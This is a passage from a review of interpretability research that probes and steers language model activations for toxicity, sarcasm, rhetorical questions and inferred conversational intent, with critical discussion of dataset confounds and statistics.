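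Toxicity is hard to detect with some other measurements. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compares 100 hateful sentences with 100 others from the same source and finds that the two groups barely separate in a model's activations. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025), which looks at how a model reacts to small disturbances, reports that toxicity is harder to detect than hidden backdoors and calls its representation diffuse and context-dependent. The first result doesn't show that a probe would fail, because distances between sentences reflect every difference between them, including topic and length. A probe can rely on a direction that accounts for a fairly small part of the total difference, as it does for sentiment.

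### Hostility that the words don't show

A text can be hateful without hateful words, so detecting it partly requires working out what it implies. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains 6,346 such tweets, each with a plain statement of its implied meaning. The labels are also less certain, because people often disagree about what a tweet implies.

Within a single dataset, linear probes still do quite well. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) fits them to text representations from NV-Embed, a model built for comparing texts. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements, the probe scored about 3 F1 points higher than a smaller, fully fine-tuned model. The two scored similarly on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and the fine-tuned model scored higher on two other datasets.

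Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tested whether hate-speech probes transfer between datasets. They averaged the activations of hateful and harmless texts and assigned each new text to the more similar average, which amounts to a difference-of-means probe on normalised vectors. Two of their datasets contain mostly explicit hate and two mostly implicit hate. They conclude that the averages are interchangeable between explicit and implicit hate, which is roughly right for the small model BERT. For OPT-125M, however, averages borrowed across the two implicit datasets kept only 64% of the original F1, leaving an F1 of about 0.5, which is close to guessing. Both models had also been fine-tuned to detect hate, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary language models.

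Their figures don't show that implicit hate is generally harder either. BERT's F1 was 0.82 on one implicit dataset and 0.74 on the other, and its scores on the explicit datasets fell in between. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on one explicit dataset and applied it to another, using averages from the new dataset, F1 was 12 to 16 points lower than for a model fine-tuned on the new dataset. The gap was 12 to 17 points when they went from explicit data to the Implicit Hate Corpus. Changing the dataset seems to matter about as much as changing from explicit to implicit hate.

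The difficulty is clearer in some kinds of text. Models fine-tuned on other datasets correctly classified only 40% to 58% of tweets that incite people indirectly. Many of these tweets, such as one appealing to a racial group's solidarity, sound neutral or even positive. Among ironic tweets, the typical errors were on question-and-answer jokes whose insult the reader has to infer.

Proskurina and colleagues also report that models need more layers to recognise implicit hate, which would support the prediction that pragmatic concepts become readable later. OPT could classify texts from one implicit dataset after an average of 10.2 of its 12 layers, compared with 9.5 and 8.9 for the explicit datasets. But texts from the Implicit Hate Corpus needed only 8.5, the fewest of all, so the evidence for a delay is weak.

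Text alone may not show whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is toxic. Members of the targeted group sometimes use the slur as a sign of pride or friendship, but the same post from an outsider could be abuse. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators judged slurs under different assumptions about whether the author belonged to the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation by language models, includes a prompt that tells the model to assume that the author does belong. Both papers concern whole moderation systems, but the same problem applies to probes. If neither the text nor the prompt reveals who is speaking, identical posts produce identical activations, so no probe can tell them apart.

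A speaker can also quote a toxic word without endorsing it. Someone who objects to a slur may have to repeat it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how classifiers then flag the objection. *ToxiFrench* (2025) distinguishes between quoting with approval, quoting without approval, and quoting that leaves the speaker's view unclear. But in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), when researchers deleted quoted passages from replies to hate speech and replaced slurs with "person", the replies' average toxicity scores stayed much the same, so most of the apparent toxicity came from the repliers' own words.

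### Surface concepts on the four tests

Sentiment does well on separation, transfer and intervention, and a shared direction captures part of it. Toxicity is weaker on the tests after separation. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), which covers the related problem of detecting malicious requests, probes scored above 98% within each dataset but lost between 15 and 99 points on new ones. Scores sometimes fell almost to zero, so irony and lying are not the only concepts on which a probe's predictions can be reversed.

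Toxicity also seems to need more than one direction. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) finds that some toxic directions are nearly identical in neighbouring layers while others differ substantially, and it treats toxicity as a subspace spanned by several directions. Subtracting a single probe direction still lowers toxicity scores, by 46% in the experiment by Lee, Bai and colleagues and by 31% to 47% in the four models that Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied. The second study measured toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that learned mostly from explicit examples, according to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), so the reduction may be largely in swearing and open abuse. The best place to intervene also varies between models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that subtracting a toxic direction at the point that was most effective in GPT-2 had almost no effect in a model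 with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Sentiment and emotion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 92% to 96% accuracy on film reviews with the best probes on an 8-billion-parameter model | 91% to 94% accuracy on labelled comments |
| Transfer | From template adjectives to real reviews; at most 3.5 points lost when emotion directions move between datasets | Good from English to Russian and French, poor to Amharic; uneven between hate datasets |
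| Shared direction | Cosine of at least 0.95 for averages, but 17% to 30% of a typical single difference | Several directions |
| Intervention | Removal costs 76% of above-chance accuracy | Subtraction lowers toxicity scores by 31% to 47% |

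## Sarcasm and rhetorical questions in labelled text

Linear probes separate sarcastic headlines from sincere ones about as accurately as they separate favourable film reviews from hostile ones. But the sarcastic headlines all come from one publisher and the sincere ones from another, so a probe can do well without detecting sarcasm. Rhetorical questions allow a stricter test because researchers have collected them from two unrelated sources. Probes trained on one source transfer only partly to the other.

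### Headlines against film reviews

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Exploring Concept Depth*. They used the same method to fit logistic regression probes throughout nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine datasets. The relevant datasets are 6,000 news headlines labelled sarcastic or not, 6,920 short film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 6,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. They trained each probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest. They also asked three other models (Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-7B) to classify the same texts in words.

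| Accuracy | LLaMA-13B, first layer | Half depth | Last layer | Average of three prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in headlines | 69.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 66.0% |
| Sentiment in film reviews | 69.7% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 71.9% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 76.4% |

Halfway through the models' layers, sarcasm was as linearly readable as sentiment and about ten points more readable than hate speech. When the models had to answer in words, they scored 25 points lower on sarcasm than on sentiment and 10 points lower than on hate speech.

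These models are now old, but newer ones give similar results. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on headlines and reviews from the same collections. Their probe, also called RAPTOR, is a logistic regression that penalises large weights, with the strength of the penalty tuned on separate examples. At each model's best layer, its accuracy was 93% to 95% for sentiment in the reviews and 90% to 97% for sarcasm in the headlines. Accuracy was 0.8 to 3.6 points higher for sentiment in the five smaller models, but higher for sarcasm in Llama-3.1-70B (96.5% against 94.7%). Accuracy for hate speech, this time from a different dataset, was only 74% to 79%.

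The study also tested a nonlinear method, xRFM, which scored within a point of RAPTOR on the headlines in every model. If xRFM had clearly beaten RAPTOR, that would have suggested that the models store the elements that clash in sarcasm but not the clash itself. Since it didn't, either the models had already computed whatever separates these headlines, or separating them doesn't require comparing those elements.

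Some of the gap returned with a cruder probe, the difference-of-means direction. Sarcasm trailed sentiment by 5 to 9 points in the four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and by 1.5 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, but it still led in the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe ignores the variation within each class, which seems to hurt detection of sarcasm more than detection of sentiment, at least in small models.

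### What the headline labels measure

Misra and Arora took the sarcastic headlines in their dataset from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the others from HuffPost. The publisher therefore determines the label, and a classifier that only learned to tell the two publishers apart could label every headline in the dataset correctly. Testing on held-out headlines can't expose this problem, because they come from the same two publishers.

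The publishers write differently. The Onion imitates deadpan news reports, often about an unnamed "area man", while HuffPost tends to address its readers. Jin and colleagues give an example of each. In the sarcastic one, Bashar al-Assad tries a little sarin gas on himself to see what it is like. The sincere one is about a chief executive who "will send your kids to school" if you work for his company.

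The Assad headline is ironic in the broad sense, since its writer openly says something she doesn't believe. But it doesn't fit the accompanying prompt's definition well, under which a sarcastic speaker means the opposite of the literal words. The headline mocks Assad with an invented event that has no obvious opposite for the writer to mean. A probe could pick it out because the event is absurd, or because the sentence reads like The Onion, without representing what the writer intended.

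This may explain why the prompted models did so badly. They had to rely on the definition, whereas the probes had learned what the labels track from thousands of examples. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues, 2025) reports a student experiment in which ChatGPT correctly classified 43 of 50 non-sarcastic headlines but only 28 of 50 sarcastic ones. A model that treats sarcasm as reversed meaning would be expected to miss it in a made-up story. The gap between probes and prompts doesn't prove this explanation, however, because Di Palma and colleagues found a similar gap for emotions in tweets, which don't have this publisher problem.

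It is hard to say how much of the probes' accuracy comes from vocabulary, because neither study included a bag-of-words baseline. At the first layer, where little more than vocabulary is available to a probe, sarcasm probes already scored about 70% in most of the models that Jin and colleagues tested. Sentiment and hate speech probes started at about the same level, so that score alone doesn't distinguish the sarcasm headlines from the other datasets. The rise to 94% in later layers doesn't prove that the probe detects sarcasm either, since a publisher's style includes sentence structure and choice of subject, which may also take a model several layers to compute.

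The depth at which sarcasm becomes readable is more suspicious, since theory predicts that it should become readable later than sentiment. A quarter of the way through Gemma-7B, the AUROC was 0.95 for sarcasm and 0.96 for sentiment. At the same relative depth, it was 0.96 for sarcasm and 0.91 for sentiment in LLaMA-7B, and 0.90 and 0.83 in the small Qwen-0.5B. (The LLaMA-7B sentiment probe was only 51% accurate at that layer, evidently because of a misplaced cut-off.) Sarcasm was thus readable about as early as sentiment, or earlier, which counts against the prediction if the probes detected sarcasm but is expected if they detected something simpler.

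### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Collecting remarks from many writers avoids the publisher problem, but someone then has to decide which remarks are sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) distinguishes intended sarcasm, which the author meant, from perceived sarcasm, which the audience perceives. Hashtags are a poor guide to intention, partly because writers also use them to discuss sarcasm and partly because many sarcastic writers use none. Annotators can only report whether a remark seems sarcastic to them. In one older collection, annotators who saw the tweets without their hashtags judged 58% of those tagged as sarcastic to be sincere.

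Oprea and Magdy therefore asked Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each participant supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and restated it sincerely. Quality checks, including a linguist's review of the explanations, left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets.

In one of the sarcastic tweets, someone thanks an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh and says the author did not disappoint. According to the explanation, the tweeter planned to fly to Singapore straight after the signing, and the author berated them for lying about the trip. The tweet mentions making the flight, but a language model, or anyone else who wasn't at the signing, is unlikely to infer why that matters.

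Three annotators then judged each tweet in the test set. Their majority verdicts matched the authors' labels with an F1 score of 0.616. Existing detectors, which were neural networks that predate current language models, scored at most 0.364. The same detectors had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets.

Part of that fall occurs because F1 depends on how common the positive class is, and only about one tweet in six in this dataset is sarcastic. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would score 0.67 on a balanced dataset but only about 0.30 on this one, and the detectors did barely better than that. The annotators' 0.616 is a fairer standard than 0.874 because they judged tweets from the same dataset, but the detectors scored far below both.

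A probe trained on annotators' labels learns what sounds sarcastic to strangers. Authors' own labels are harder to predict, and a low score could mean either that the model failed to represent the author's intention or that the tweet gave too little evidence of it. The 66% to 97% accuracies on headlines were not measured against either kind of label, since no one asked the writers or an audience about each headline.

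The authors' labels also cover several kinds of text. Of the 777 sarcastic tweets, the linguist classed only 324 as sarcasm in the narrow sense of contradicting the facts to criticise someone. Another 245 were irony without an obvious target, and the rest were satire, overstatement, understatement or rhetorical questions. A general direction for what people call sarcasm would have to work for all of these.

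### Sarcasm written by language models

Researchers increasingly rely on labelled sarcastic text generated by language models, which can produce any amount of it. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models detected this synthetic sarcasm almost perfectly but did no better than chance on sarcasm from human speech. After examining the geometry of the models' activations and the entropy of the texts, and intervening on the models, they attribute the gap to a shortcut, in which the models recognise statistical traces of generated text but miss the cues that make a remark ironic.

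Entropy measures how hard the next word is to predict. A choice among sixteen equally likely words has an entropy of 4 bits, and a choice among four has 2 bits. Language models favour likely words, so their text tends to have low entropy. If sarcastic and sincere examples differ in entropy, that difference can reveal the label. The difference might arise because the generator reuses a few mock-enthusiastic openings when asked for sarcasm. A detector that has learned to spot those openings would miss sarcasm from people who don't use them.

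Machine-written examples don't always cause this problem, since the emotion directions that Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted from such text transferred well. One possible reason is that a model prompted to express joy uses much the same words as a joyful person, while one prompted for sarcasm may exaggerate a few standard signals. People's sarcasm often depends on circumstances they share with their listeners, which a generated example must omit or spell out.

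Mahato and colleagues go further and call the models "semantically blind" to the cues that irony depends on. Other results suggest that this is too strong a claim about language models in general. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) uses human-written Reddit comments, half of them sarcastic. GPT-4 classified 70% of the comments correctly without training for the task. A version of Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on such comments reached 83%, about the average human level. Earlier, *SarcasmBench* (2024) found that prompted models did worse than purpose-trained detectors on six sarcasm datasets.

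Models trained on human examples can evidently learn to detect a fair amount of human sarcasm. This is compatible with a method that works on synthetic sarcasm doing no better than guessing on human speech. But fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the 83% score doesn't measure how much sarcasm a linear probe could have found in the original model. A probe's near-perfect score on generated sarcasm means little until the same probe has worked on sarcasm that people wrote.

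### Rhetorical questions from Twitter and Reddit

A rhetorical question has the form of a request for information, but the speaker isn't asking for any. Someone who says "Who would ever agree with this?" is usually criticising an idea. As with irony, the speaker's meaning openly differs from the literal meaning of the words. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) used two datasets with different authors, sources and annotation rules in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* to test whether probes transfer between datasets and whether they rely on the same direction.

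The first dataset has 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the preceding tweet, and 47% are rhetorical. The second has 971 questions from Reddit, each with the paragraph that contains it, and 63% are rhetorical. The main experiments used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers took the activation at the last token and reduced it to the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. This changed the AUROC of the difference of means by less than one point. They then compared the difference of means with two other linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

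Within a dataset, the probes did well, but not as well as probes for sentiment. The two trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and the difference of means reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers. Jin and colleagues recorded an AUROC of 0.98 for sentiment and 0.92 for hate speech in LLaMA-13B. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, and people may disagree more about whether a question is rhetorical than about whether a reviewer liked a film.

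When Yao and colleagues applied the directions from one dataset to the other, the AUROC was still 0.7 to 0.8. This is a partial success on the transfer test, since the probes lost some accuracy but remained well above chance. The evidence for a shared direction is weaker, because the Twitter and Reddit directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4, an angle of 66 to 78 degrees.

That angle makes the two directions look more different than they are in practice. If activations varied equally in all directions and followed bell curves, and one direction scored 0.85, another at a cosine of 0.3 to it would score only about 0.62. The borrowed directions scored higher. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two directions that are far apart can still give related scores. The rank correlation between the scores from borrowed and home-grown directions was moderate,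 though for the trained probes it often fell to 0.5 or below in deeper layers.

The researchers also compared the 20% of questions that each direction scored highest, dividing the number of questions in both groups by the number in either. This overlap was often below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical groups. For the 20% with the lowest scores, it was about 0.3 to 0.4. They infer that ordinary questions are fairly uniform, while rhetorical questions are varied and each direction captures a different part of them.

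An overlap of 0.2 means that a third of each top group also appears in the other, compared with a fifth by chance. The overlap can be this low even when two detectors agree perfectly about which questions are rhetorical. For example, two detectors might both rank every rhetorical question in the Reddit data above every ordinary one, but each order the questions within each class at random. Because 63% of the questions are rhetorical, each top fifth would contain fewer than a third of them, and the expected overlap would be about 0.19. The bottom fifth would contain more than half of the ordinary questions, so the expected overlap there would be about 0.37. These figures are close to those Yao and colleagues report.

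The same calculation for Twitter gives 0.27 for the top and 0.23 for the bottom, so the mix of classes can't explain why agreement would be lower at the top there too. Still, the low overlap is mainly evidence that the directions differ in which questions they rank as most rhetorical, and weaker evidence that they differ in which questions they classify as rhetorical at all.

Some of the disagreement appears even within a single dataset. The cosine between the difference-of-means direction and those of the trained probes was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter and around 0.5 on Reddit. Their top groups overlapped by only about 0.25, but the two trained probes found almost exactly the same direction. A low cosine between datasets is therefore less striking than if all the methods had agreed within each dataset.

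### What each direction picks out

To see what the directions had captured, Yao and colleagues scored the Reddit questions with both difference-of-means directions at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. Questions that organise an argument scored high on the direction from Reddit. The top-scoring example is a passage about human self-importance, where "Who but us cares?", "But what does it accomplish?" and "So?" each introduce a new step. In the second-highest example, "Why not?" sets up an explanation of why fan fiction writers borrow other people's characters.

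The direction from Twitter ranked short, abrupt questions highly. One of its top three examples begins "Wait, what?" and teases someone about the height of Estonia's hills. Another is a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke question. The second-ranked example is labelled as an ordinary question. Its writer seems to want to know why some people are seeking visitation rights and whether they are trying to get around a legal issue. The direction seems to have responded to its form, a string of pointed questions.

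The top examples on each direction ranked quite differently on the other. The top three on the Twitter direction ranked 230th, 146th and 237th on the Reddit direction. The top three on the Reddit direction ranked 15th, 108th and 240th on the Twitter direction, so the top Reddit example ranked high on both.

Length may account for part of this. The top 1% of passages averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. Yao and colleagues take the difference as support for their reading, since an extended argument takes more words than an interjection. But the average passage in the dataset has 58.5 tokens, so the top passages for both directions were unusually long. A probe that partly detects length could transfer between the datasets for reasons unrelated to rhetorical intent. Comparing passages of similar length would show how much this matters.

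The researchers conclude that models encode rhetorical questions along several directions. The transfer results suggest that the encoding is partly shared, with a common component that gives an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 and further components that help in only one of the two settings. Sentiment has a similar structure, but the shared part seems to be relatively smaller for rhetorical questions. Researchers studying deception have also found several directions where one might have expected a single one.

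Yao and colleagues ran a small steering experiment to test whether the Twitter direction affects what a model writes. They gave Qwen3-32B the context from each of 400 Twitter examples and asked for a follow-up question, while adding different amounts of the difference-of-means direction at one of seven layers. GPT-5.1 then rated each question from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). The ratings rose fairly steadily with the amount added, reaching about 7 at several layers with the larger amounts. The effect was largest at layers 38, 43 and 45.

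This is better evidence than a probe score, but the experiment did not include a random direction for comparison. It also did not test whether the Reddit direction produces questions that build an argument while the Twitter direction produces interjections. That result would have been the most informative, since it would have been good evidence that the model uses the two directions for different things. Yao and colleagues call the steering results preliminary.

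Gao and colleagues report that steering for sarcasm succeeded every time, both towards the concept and away from it. They counted a trial as a success if it moved the probe's own score past a target, and they chose the amount to add so that it would. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model became more sarcastic. They tested the effect on model-written text only for sentiment.

### Stable directions within one dataset

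Sarcasm directions from the headlines look much more consistent than those for rhetorical questions, but researchers measured the consistency of the sarcasm directions within a single dataset. Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the training examples, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times at each layer. They averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. Across three models and six datasets, including the headlines, the median for RAPTOR was 0.90 when averaged over layers and about 1.00 at the most stable layer. Wizwand's *Concept vector stability on Sarcasm*, a benchmark results page, lists averages of 0.92 and 0.98 for RAPTOR on the headlines in two other models.

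Directions that come from averaging are even more stable. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) because single probes vary with the examples used to fit them. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 descriptions for each of several concepts, such as "Bird", half of them about the concept and half not. They fitted 1,000 probes to random samples of 2,000 descriptions each, and modelled the resulting directions as a Gaussian distribution around their average. Their concepts didn't include sarcasm, but Wizwand lists cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for GCS on the headlines.

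The cosines are this high partly because any two refits share about four-fifths of their examples when each drops a random fifth of the data. The more basic difference from the study of rhetorical questions is that all the refits use headlines from the same two publishers.

Suppose a fitted direction has three perpendicular parts: one that any sarcasm dataset would produce (squared length 0.3), one specific to the dataset (0.6), and random error from the choice of examples (0.1). Two probes fitted to separate samples of the same dataset share the first two parts, so their cosine is 0.9. Probes fitted to different datasets share only the first part, so their cosine is 0.3. A direction can therefore change little when refitted to new samples of the same dataset, even though most of it is useless on other datasets.

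The theory in *RAPTOR* implies the same thing. In a simplified model, Gao and colleagues show that the cosine between probes trained on independent samples is about α²/(α² + σ²), where α is the length of the part that carries the signal and σ is the length of the error. The signal is whatever predicts the labels, which for the headlines includes everything that reliably distinguishes The Onion from HuffPost. More headlines would shrink σ and bring the cosine closer to 1, even if the direction had nothing to do with sarcasm.

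## Controlled sentence pairs: reading intent and implied meaning

Researchers who write their own texts can remove most of the differences that separate The Onion from HuffPost. One way is to end both texts in a pair with the same words and change only what comes before them. For example, a message can end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now" whether the sender wants praise or criticism. A probe on the activation after those words can tell the two apart only if that activation contains information from the earlier text.

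*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) applied this design to people who share something they made and want either recognition or an evaluation. In one pair, the sender of the birdhouse message first says either that she is proud of this one or that she would rather hear the flaws now than after publishing.

The words in the opening could still reveal the intent, because "proud" goes with one intent and "flaws" with the other. Kwon therefore wrote eight differently worded openings for each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth, then did the same with a bag-of-words baseline. If the baseline does no better than guessing, the words in the training openings don't help identify the intent in the test pair.

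### When the sender states the intent

On Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe classified 74% of the messages correctly at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and all of them at layer 24. A bag-of-words classifier scored 48%, and probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61%. Kwon also made a deliberately leaky version of the dataset, with distinctive wording and no held-out phrasings, on which the probe scored 100% at every layer. A perfect score in the early layers is therefore a warning sign that vocabulary reveals the label, while a gradual climb suggests that the model is computing something.

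Accuracy also climbs across layers for another concept that individual words don't reveal. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) probes Gemma 3 4B for whether a philosophical statement is coherent, keeping all versions of a statement on the same side of the train-test split. The probe's accuracy rises from 50% at the input to 79% at layer 18, while the study's word-based classifier scores 49%.

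Kwon's probe also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters. It scored 99% on versions of two models without instruction training, so models seem to learn to represent this intent from predicting text. When both kinds of opening contained an explicit request, such as "please just celebrate this with me", the probe still scored 96% to 100% at its best layer in four models, so it was detecting more than the presence of a request.

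These scores rest on fewer examples than the 120 messages suggest, because only 16 openings determine the labels. Even if the openings were independent and a probe classified all 16 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). Results from the other models don't reduce this uncertainty much, because those models were tested on the same openings.

Bag-of-words is also a rather weak baseline because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated words, whereas a language model gives them similar activations from the first layers. A probe could therefore generalise to new phrasings by detecting the vocabulary of criticism, which may explain some of the 74% at layer 6. A baseline that averages word embeddings (vectors that are similar for words with similar meanings) would show how much this explains.

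The results don't clearly support the prediction that pragmatic concepts become readable in later layers than sentiment. The intent probe reached 99% by layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, while Di Palma and colleagues' best last-token sentiment probe in a Llama model of the same size was at layer 14. But the datasets are very different, and a fairer test would need senders who, unlike these, don't say outright what they want.

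### When the sender leaves it unstated

In another set of messages, the sender mentions only a circumstance. She says either that the object is a birthday present for her mother, which implies that she wants recognition, or that it is going in her portfolio, which implies that she wants an evaluation. Probes decoded this implied intent with 87% to 95% accuracy across six models, compared with 65% for a bag-of-words baseline.

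Kwon also tested whether senders describing a difficulty want support or practical help, when again they don't say which. Another test was whether they want to vent or find a solution, and there they do say.

| What the sender wants | Stated or inferred | Models | Bag-of-words | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | Stated | 6 | 46–48% | 100% |
| Recognition or evaluation, both as requests | Stated | 4 | 69% | 96–100% |
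| To vent or to find a solution | Stated | 2 | 79% | 97–100% |
| Recognition or evaluation | Inferred | 6 | 65% | 87–95% |
| Support or help | Inferred | 6 | 57% | 71–86% |

Probes do worse on inferred intent, and their lead over bag-of-words shrinks from more than 50 points in the first row to between 14 and 29 in the last. The models don't necessarily represent inferred intent less well, because some of the labels, which Kwon assigned when writing the messages, are debatable. For example, someone who has made a birthday present might well want to hear about its flaws before the party.

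A birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so the probe might have detected warmth rather than intent. To check this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent. Within either tone, the probe was 100% accurate. A probe trained on warm messages classified 83% of neutral ones correctly in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on neutral messages classified 75% to 80% of warm ones correctly. Warmth was constant in each probe's training data, so the probes had not simply learned it, but changing only the tone lowered their accuracy by 17 to 37 points. Performance fell far less when Maheswaran and Desarkar tested emotion directions on an entirely different dataset. Kwon's figures are accuracies, which, unlike AUROCs, depend on the cut-off, so a misplaced cut-off may explain some of the drop in Kwon's probes.

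None of these contrasts involves a mismatch between words and meaning. The sender of the birdhouse message means what she says about the birdhouse, and the context alone determines the label. A weighted sum can therefore recover such a label without the multiplication that irony and lying require. The same design could test irony if researchers paired both praise and blame with both good and bad situations, so that neither the remark nor the situation alone predicted the label.

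### Templates and natural messages

Success on artificial text may not carry over to natural text, as Mahato and colleagues found with synthetic sarcasm. Kwon's messages come from templates rather than a language model, but templates have regularities too.

As a check, Kwon wrote 23 more messages without a template, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone", and the template-trained probe classified all of them correctly. Its training messages stated what the sender wanted, while this example only implies it, so the result is some evidence that stated and implied intent share a direction.

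This is weak evidence, however. Getting 23 out of 23 right is compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%, and Kwon wrote both sets of messages. The new set also had no bag-of-words score. Vocabulary alone might have been enough to sort the messages, because people announcing a personal milestone tend to use different words from people asking for a critique. Kwon calls the test a smoke test, meaning a quick check for gross failure, and doesn't claim that it represents real conversations. A better test would collect messages from strangers and ask them what kind of reply they had wanted, much as Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to label their own sarcasm.

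### Steering towards the sender's intent

A probe could read the sender's intent perfectly in Qwen2.5-3B, but the model's replies often didn't match that intent. When the sender wanted recognition, only 65% of replies fit that wish, and the rest offered feedback that the sender hadn't asked for. Kwon measured this by checking replies for listed phrases that offer feedback or help. On a sample of 60 replies, this method matched the majority judgment of three human raters 88% of the time.

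Kwon first tried steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe did best. This failed and tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then used the weights of a logistic regression probe at layer 30, chosen by a search over layers, as the steering direction. Adding this direction raised the rate of honouring from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At higher strengths, the replies became incoherent. An explicit instruction in the prompt worked about as well, at 93%, but a vague suggestion to consider what the person was looking for reduced the rate to 45%.

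This looks like the reverse of what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, their best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as their best probes were. But Kwon changed both the direction and the layer, and acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the two. A later sweep over layers, which seems to have used logistic directions throughout, partly separates them. Steering at layer 24 left the rate at 67%, while layer 28 raised it to 100%. So the layer matters a lot, and the difference of means might have worked at layer 30, where Kwon didn't try it.

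The difference of means may also have failed because the change in activations from "evaluate" to "recognise" varied so much between pairs that the average represented none of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 datasets and finds that difference-of-means steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. This variation would be easy to measure with Kwon's pairs.

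Steering also helped two other models with similar room for improvement, raising the rate from 60% to 95% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 85% in Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining three already followed the intent 82% to 93% of the time, and steering made no clear difference. Because Kwon searched for the best layer in each model, some of the gains could be due to chance. For two models, Kwon chose the layer using half of the objects and tested it on the other half, where the rate still rose from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama. This test used new objects but not necessarily new phrasings.

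The comparison with random directions is less reassuring. Kwon steered replies to 24 messages towards evaluation and then towards recognition, and counted how many more replies contained feedback when steered towards evaluation. The intent direction produced a difference of 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, in each case one more than the best of 48 random directions of the same length. In Llama it tied with the best random direction, although it was clearly ahead when the replies were longer. For support against help, the contrast where intent has to be inferred and the vocabulary reveals it least, some random directions beat the learned one in both models tested. Probes can read that intent to some extent, but there is no evidence that the direction they use controls the reply.

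Even where steering works, it is unclear what the direction encodes. When Kwon steered towards recognition on messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. A direction for "the sender wants recognition" could cause this drop, but so could one for "withhold feedback". Kwon argues against the second reading on the grounds that the direction has a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 with one fitted to whether replies contain feedback. But as with the rhetorical questions, directions with a low cosine can still overlap a good deal. Asking the steered model what the sender wants would be more informative, since a direction that only suppresses feedback should not change the answer.

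A similar gap between representing something and using it appears in practical reasoning. When people ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models say "walk", even though the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 100 such scenarios with versions without the hidden requirement. On scenarios outside the training data, probes told the versions apart with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B.

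The researchers then made a copy of each prompt that stated the requirement outright, and replaced the final token's activation in the original with the one from the copy. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies the odds about 600-fold. In GPT-OSS-20B, it barely changed the odds. The probes may partly detect the edits to the prompts, since the versions have to differ in wording. The task also isn't quite implicature, because nobody in the scenario is hinting at anything.

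### Politeness and indirect refusal

Japanese builds some pragmatic distinctions into its grammar. For instance, a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager has to use honorific verb forms. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) wrote 56 pairs of scenarios for each of four such distinctions. Braun probed TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese-English model, at the last token of the prompt, before any reply.

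They detected with 96% accuracy whether a scenario called for honorifics. But the scenario has to mention who is talking to whom, so a word such as "client" might be enough to classify it. The study includes no held-out phrasings or bag-of-words baseline to check this.

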